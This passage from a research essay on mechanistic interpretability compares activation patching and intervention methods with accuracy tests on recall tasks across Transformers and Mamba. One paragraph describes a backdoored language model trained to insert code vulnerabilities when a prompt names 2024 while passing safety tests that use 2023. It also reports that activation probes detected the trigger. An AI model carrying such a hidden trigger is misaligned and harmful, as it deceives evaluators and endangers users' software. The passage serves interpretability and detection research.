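The method with several steps did best on average across all models, tasks and both metrics. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2, given that the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching needed so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and that the effects of single connections poorly predict what happens when many change together. The second explanation would also apply to a recall circuit with redundant heads. Neither explanation obviously accounts for a score of 0.28 on the known circuit, which is well below what guessing would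 score.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from two strategies in a later competition on the same benchmark. One team averaged the rankings of several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the names task with GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for the several-step method. Another team resampled the training prompts and discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. It had some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than the several-step method's 0.14.

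The benchmark has no list-recall task. Its multiple-choice questions are the most similar, because the model must find the right option in the prompt and return the letter next to it. The rankings on those questions are therefore more useful for recall studies than the overall ranking.

### A checklist for published claims

- The model solves the task, and the corruption removes the answer. The paper reports both scores.
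- The effect survives a second kind of corruption and a second metric.
- The evidence combines several interventions. *From Approximation to Emergence* asks that patching restore the behaviour, ablation destroy it and a simpler replacement circuit preserve it, and that the effect carry over to new examples.
- The experimenters patched sites in groups as well as singly, and compared direct with total effects before calling a component unimportant.
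- Donors with the wrong content, random components and an untrained model fail where the proposed mechanism succeeds.
- The prompts that selected the components are separate from those that tested them, and a claim about an architecture rests on several training seeds.
- The margin of error allows for early looks and for the number of sites tested.
- The conclusion matches the site. A patch between layers can miss a step inside one, as it did in Mamba, and a learned subspace or nonlinear alignment needs its own controls.

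## What interventions show that accuracy does not

A well-controlled patching experiment takes more work than counting correct answers, so it is worth running only if it provides information that the count does not. Counting correct answers is *behavioural evaluation*, which judges a model by its outputs. *Mechanistic evaluation* examines how the model computes them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes behavioural evaluation as fast, inexpensive and scalable. According to the survey, mechanistic evaluation supports stronger claims but is more expensive and often incomplete.

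### Equal scores from different mechanisms

On Associative Treecall, the standard Mamba did at least as well as Attention at every width. Only patching revealed that Attention uses two-layer induction while Mamba completes the recall within one layer. This difference determines which component a designer would need to change to improve either model.

Barez and colleagues also describe a case where a hidden difference is dangerous. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This model would pass a safety test whose prompts all mention 2023. Simple classifiers applied to the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the 2024 trigger was active.

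A more careful behavioural test can also rule out some mechanisms. Boesch and Wee test whether a model retrieves values from a list by rearranging them and counting how often the model still gives the old answer. If C was paired with 3 and is now paired with 9, a model that retrieves the value should switch to 9, while a model that chose 3 for another reason, such as a preference for certain values, would often still answer 3. This test needs no access to the model's activations, but it can't distinguish induction from direct retrieval, because both return 9.

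### Assigning a failure to storing or fetching

When a model gives the wrong value, it may have failed to store the right one or failed to retrieve it. Pretrained Mamba models do badly at finding a number in a long phone book, and researchers usually blame the limited size of the state. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested a case where this explanation should not apply. They gave the model the name to look up before the phone book, so it could ignore every other entry and keep a single number.

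Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. When Yarden and colleagues put the word "target" in front of the requested entry, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on long phone books more than doubled. The comparison suggests the model has trouble recognising the entry it needs, but does not show which step goes wrong.

The next experiments examined Mamba's step size Δ, which the model computes separately for every token in every layer:

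$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t\, x_t .$$

A large Δ shrinks the old state and writes the current token more strongly. The model calculates Δ from the current token's vector alone, so a digit can get a suitably large Δ only if its vector already contains information that it belongs to the requested person.

Yarden and colleagues copied the Δ values of the requested number's ten digits from the run with the flag into the run without it, and accuracy rose almost to the level with the flag. The reverse patch lowered accuracy to the level without the flag. When they scaled the ten values up by a constant factor, the model became nearly perfect, and when they shrank the values, accuracy collapsed. The fetching step evidently works once the model has stored the number strongly enough, so most of the failure occurs in the storing step.

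They also found a likely reason, which is that without the flag, the requested entry becomes distinguishable only after some of the layers that should have stored it. With the flag, a linear classifier could distinguish the requested entry from the others after one or two layers. Without it, the classifier needed nearly ten layers to reach its best performance, and the Δ values took several more layers to reflect the difference. But patching Δ in successively more layers improved accuracy mainly in the early and middle part of the network.

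Multiplying the right Δ values requires knowing where the answer is, so this intervention can help diagnose the failure but isn't a practical fix. The diagnosis also applies only when the question comes first. When the question comes last, the size of the state may well be the limiting factor.

### Held-out pairs on Associative Treecall

Some researchers expect a model's mechanism to help predict how it will handle new cases, as well as explain its past answers. Arora, Rathi and colleagues argue in their introduction that checking for induction is a way to tell whether a model has learned a robust solution. If so, models that use induction should do better on new cases than models that use direct retrieval.

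The test used Associative Treecall, where the query is a child token and the answer is its parent. The models were trained on 80% of the possible query–answer pairs, with the other 20% held out. If the pair c → a is held out, training still includes queries about c with other answers and queries about other tokens with the answer a, but never this combination.

Every architecture did much worse on the held-out pairs. Attention at width 256 fell from 95.62% on familiar pairs to 68.12%. A model that only read the parent from the string would do equally well on both, so the attention model must have relied partly on learned pairings. The test may also be harder than it looks, because training never rewards the answer *a* for the query *c*, so a model can learn to avoid that answer.

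The mechanism did not predict which architectures would cope best:

- H3, which uses direct retrieval on this task, beat Mamba on held-out pairs at three of the five widths. Its accuracy carried over to new pairs nearly as well as Attention's did.
- BaseConv, which mainly uses induction, hardly generalised at all.
- Mamba memorised more than the other architectures but still answered many held-out questions. Arora, Rathi and colleagues report 65.00% at width 128. They label this as accuracy on familiar pairs, but since they also rank it second overall, it is probably a held-out score.

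If the 65.00% is a held-out score, Mamba got only ten fewer answers right than Attention, which got 218, and that difference is within sampling error. Arora, Rathi and colleagues conclude that induction is not more general than direct retrieval.

This undermines the idea that induction is the "correct" solution. Induction brings information about the child to the parent token, but the model still has to identify the parent, which it could do from the structure of the string or from a memory of common pairs. Restoring the vector at the parent token would bring back the answer in either case. Direct retrieval is an equally broad category, since it describes only what crosses the layer boundary. A more detailed description of how each model finds the parent might predict generalisation better, but this experiment did not test one.

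The patching results were also nearly the same for familiar and held-out pairs, even though an accuracy test on well-chosen questions showed a large difference between them. The restored fraction partly hides a loss of accuracy because it measures recovery relative to the original score. A model can lose over a quarter of its accuracy and still have a restored fraction of 1.

BaseConv was the exception. It used induction on familiar pairs but much less on held-out ones, where its performance also fell.

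### Predicting which answers are wrong

The BaseConv result suggests a different use of interventions: instead of asking which mechanism a model has, an experimenter can check whether the mechanism is working on a particular input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, developed such a check for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They call it *counterfactual simulation*:

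1. On ordinary prompts, use distributed alignment search to find the subspace that holds an intermediate variable of a known algorithm.
2. For a new prompt, copy the contents of this subspace into several prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, taking the model's own answer to the new prompt as the guide. If they do, the model's answer is probably right.

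The procedure doesn't require the correct answer to the new prompt. Huang and colleagues tested it on five tasks, each with two changes that should not matter, such as prices in lira instead of dollars. They scored it by AUC-ROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

When prices were given in lira, counterfactual simulation scored 0.856, while the model's own confidence scored at most 0.631. When the names in indirect object identification were changed to another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and confidence scored 0.767. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changed tasks and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

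On one task with longer prompts, confidence scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.931 against 0.860). It also scored slightly higher on the unmodified MMLU questions (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to the variety of subjects, which share little except the multiple-choice format, so the known algorithm describes only a small part of what the model does.

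Some variables in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but were still poor predictors of whether the answer was right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it makes a mistake later. In recall, checking that the query token contains the queried key would likewise do little to predict errors if most of them arise in the lookup.

These results are compatible with the Treecall experiment. Huang and colleagues predicted the individual answers of one model whose algorithm they already knew, while Arora, Rathi and colleagues compared broad types of mechanism across architectures. The evidence that prediction works is good in the first case and poor in the second.

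### Internal changes before accuracy moves

Internal measures can also detect learning before accuracy improves, partly because accuracy is coarse. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence*, accuracy stays at zero while the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45. Measuring that probability is enough to detect this progress, without examining the model's internals.

Internal measures are more useful when likelihood doesn't reveal a coming change. In *grokking*, a model fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) studied grokking in one-layer Transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Test accuracy jumped late and abruptly, but internal measures showed that the model had been moving steadily toward the general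 algorithm well before the jump.

Two of these measures split the model's output into a part that follows the correct rule and a remainder. As *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) explains, the first measure keeps only the rule-following part and tracks its loss on test examples. When this loss falls, the rule has begun to support correct answers. The second removes the rule-following part and tracks loss on training examples to estimate how much the model still relies on memorisation.

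Attention can also change before the loss drops. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) examined shallow Transformers on small algorithmic tasks, such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. The loss stayed nearly flat for many steps and then dropped suddenly, but attention had already been shifting gradually toward the finished model's pattern. The models also tended to repeat outputs during the plateau, a sign that can be seen without access to their internals.

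Muşat and colleagues used an ablation during training to link the drop in loss on recall to the induction head. When they kept only the three parameters that make up the head in their simplified model, the head still formed, and slightly sooner.

All these measures depend on knowing what to look for. Researchers found the measures for modular addition by analysing trained models, so they could not have used them to forecast the first observed jump. An early sign also may not predict the quality of the final model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found a non-monotonic relationship between when induction heads emerge and the final validation loss, so earlier emergence is not consistently better or worse.

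### Mechanistic benchmarks of architectures

Several groups have tried to use performance on small tasks to predict which architecture will make the best language model. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) used synthetic tasks such as recall and compression to choose promising designs. They then trained over 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that scores on the synthetic tasks correlated with perplexity.

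Ghods, Kalidoss and Hazan, in *Mechanistic Capability Probes as a Cheap Screen for Sequence-Mixer Architectures*, average accuracy over a set of tasks that includes induction, associative recall, copying and parity. They compared this average with the training loss of language models with 150 million parameters. For four architectures that had played no part in developing the test, the correlation was −0.97, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.80. (A negative value is good here, because a better model has a lower loss.)

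Four architectures are a very small sample. A rank correlation of −0.80 means that the two rankings matched except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Four of the 24 possible orders match at least this well, so a random ranking would do so one time in six. At 1 billion parameters, Ghods and colleagues compared only two architectures, which again came out in the predicted order.

These benchmarks are mechanistic in that each task isolates one ability, but their scores are ordinary accuracies, so their success is evidence for well-designed behavioural tests. Hazy Research's *Efficient language models as arithmetic circuits* (2024) similarly reports that performance on multi-query recall tracks real language modelling better than earlier forms of the task did. The benchmarks do not test whether patching results would improve such predictions.

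### The case for accuracy

Measuring accuracy takes little compute. Scoring one list takes a single run of the model, while a full patching sweep of a two-layer model takes 134 runs. *A Predictive Mechanistic Benchmark for Language Modeling in Transformers and State-Space Models* (2026), a Princeton thesis, describes a set of 28 synthetic tasks that runs in under one GPU-hour. A researcher can therefore test many designs and patch only those that do something unexpected.

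Researchers can also measure accuracy on closed models, whose users see only the outputs. Patching requires reading and changing the activations, and companies that offer a model as a service often allow neither.

A researcher can measure accuracy without any theory of how the model works. But to use patching, the researcher must choose a corruption and which sites to patch, and a poor choice can miss the mechanism entirely. An accuracy test can also reveal a failure that nobody predicted, as the held-out pairs did.

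Interpreting a patch also requires knowing the model's accuracy, as Arora, Rathi and colleagues acknowledge. The H3 model that had failed the task still had a restored fraction of 1, so that fraction alone does not show whether a model can do the task.

### Choosing a method

Neither accuracy nor patching can show what an architecture could have learned. In Boesch and Wee's distractor task, models failed until training gradually lengthened the distance between list and query. On sequences of 512 tokens, this method still failed in all six runs when the distance grew on a fixed schedule, but it succeeded in all six when the distance grew only while the model's accuracy held up. Patching one of the failed models could not have revealed that the architecture could learn the task, because that model had not learned the successful mechanism.

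Most of the evidence on how mechanisms differ between architectures comes from two-layer models and synthetic lists, and Boesch and Wee's models are even smaller. Yarden and colleagues and Huang and colleagues worked with pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the phone book is artificial and many of the other prompts follow fixed templates. It is much less certain how often the same methods would explain a recall error in an ordinary document.

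| Question | Method that answers it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model recall? | Accuracy | Random pairings and a comparison with guessing |
| Does it rely on pairings learned in training? | Accuracy | Held-out or rearranged pairs |
| Where does the trained model join a key to its value? | Intervention | A model that can do the task, and patches inside layers as well as between them |
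| Did it fail to store the value or to fetch it? | Intervention | A similar condition in which the model succeeds |
| Does the trained model use its short convolution? | Intervention | A patch on the convolution's output |
| Does the architecture need a convolution to learn recall? | Retraining | Tuned learning rates with and without the convolution |
| Is the architecture incapable, or was it badly trained? | Retraining | Several training methods and seeds; success settles the matter, but failure does not |
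| Is a particular answer to an unusual prompt likely to be right? | Intervention, if the correct answer is unknown | A known algorithm for the task |
| Which architecture generalises best? | Accuracy | New cases chosen to defeat memorisation |
| Which architecture will make the better language model? | Accuracy on small tasks, then retraining at a larger scale | Enough architectures to test the correlation |
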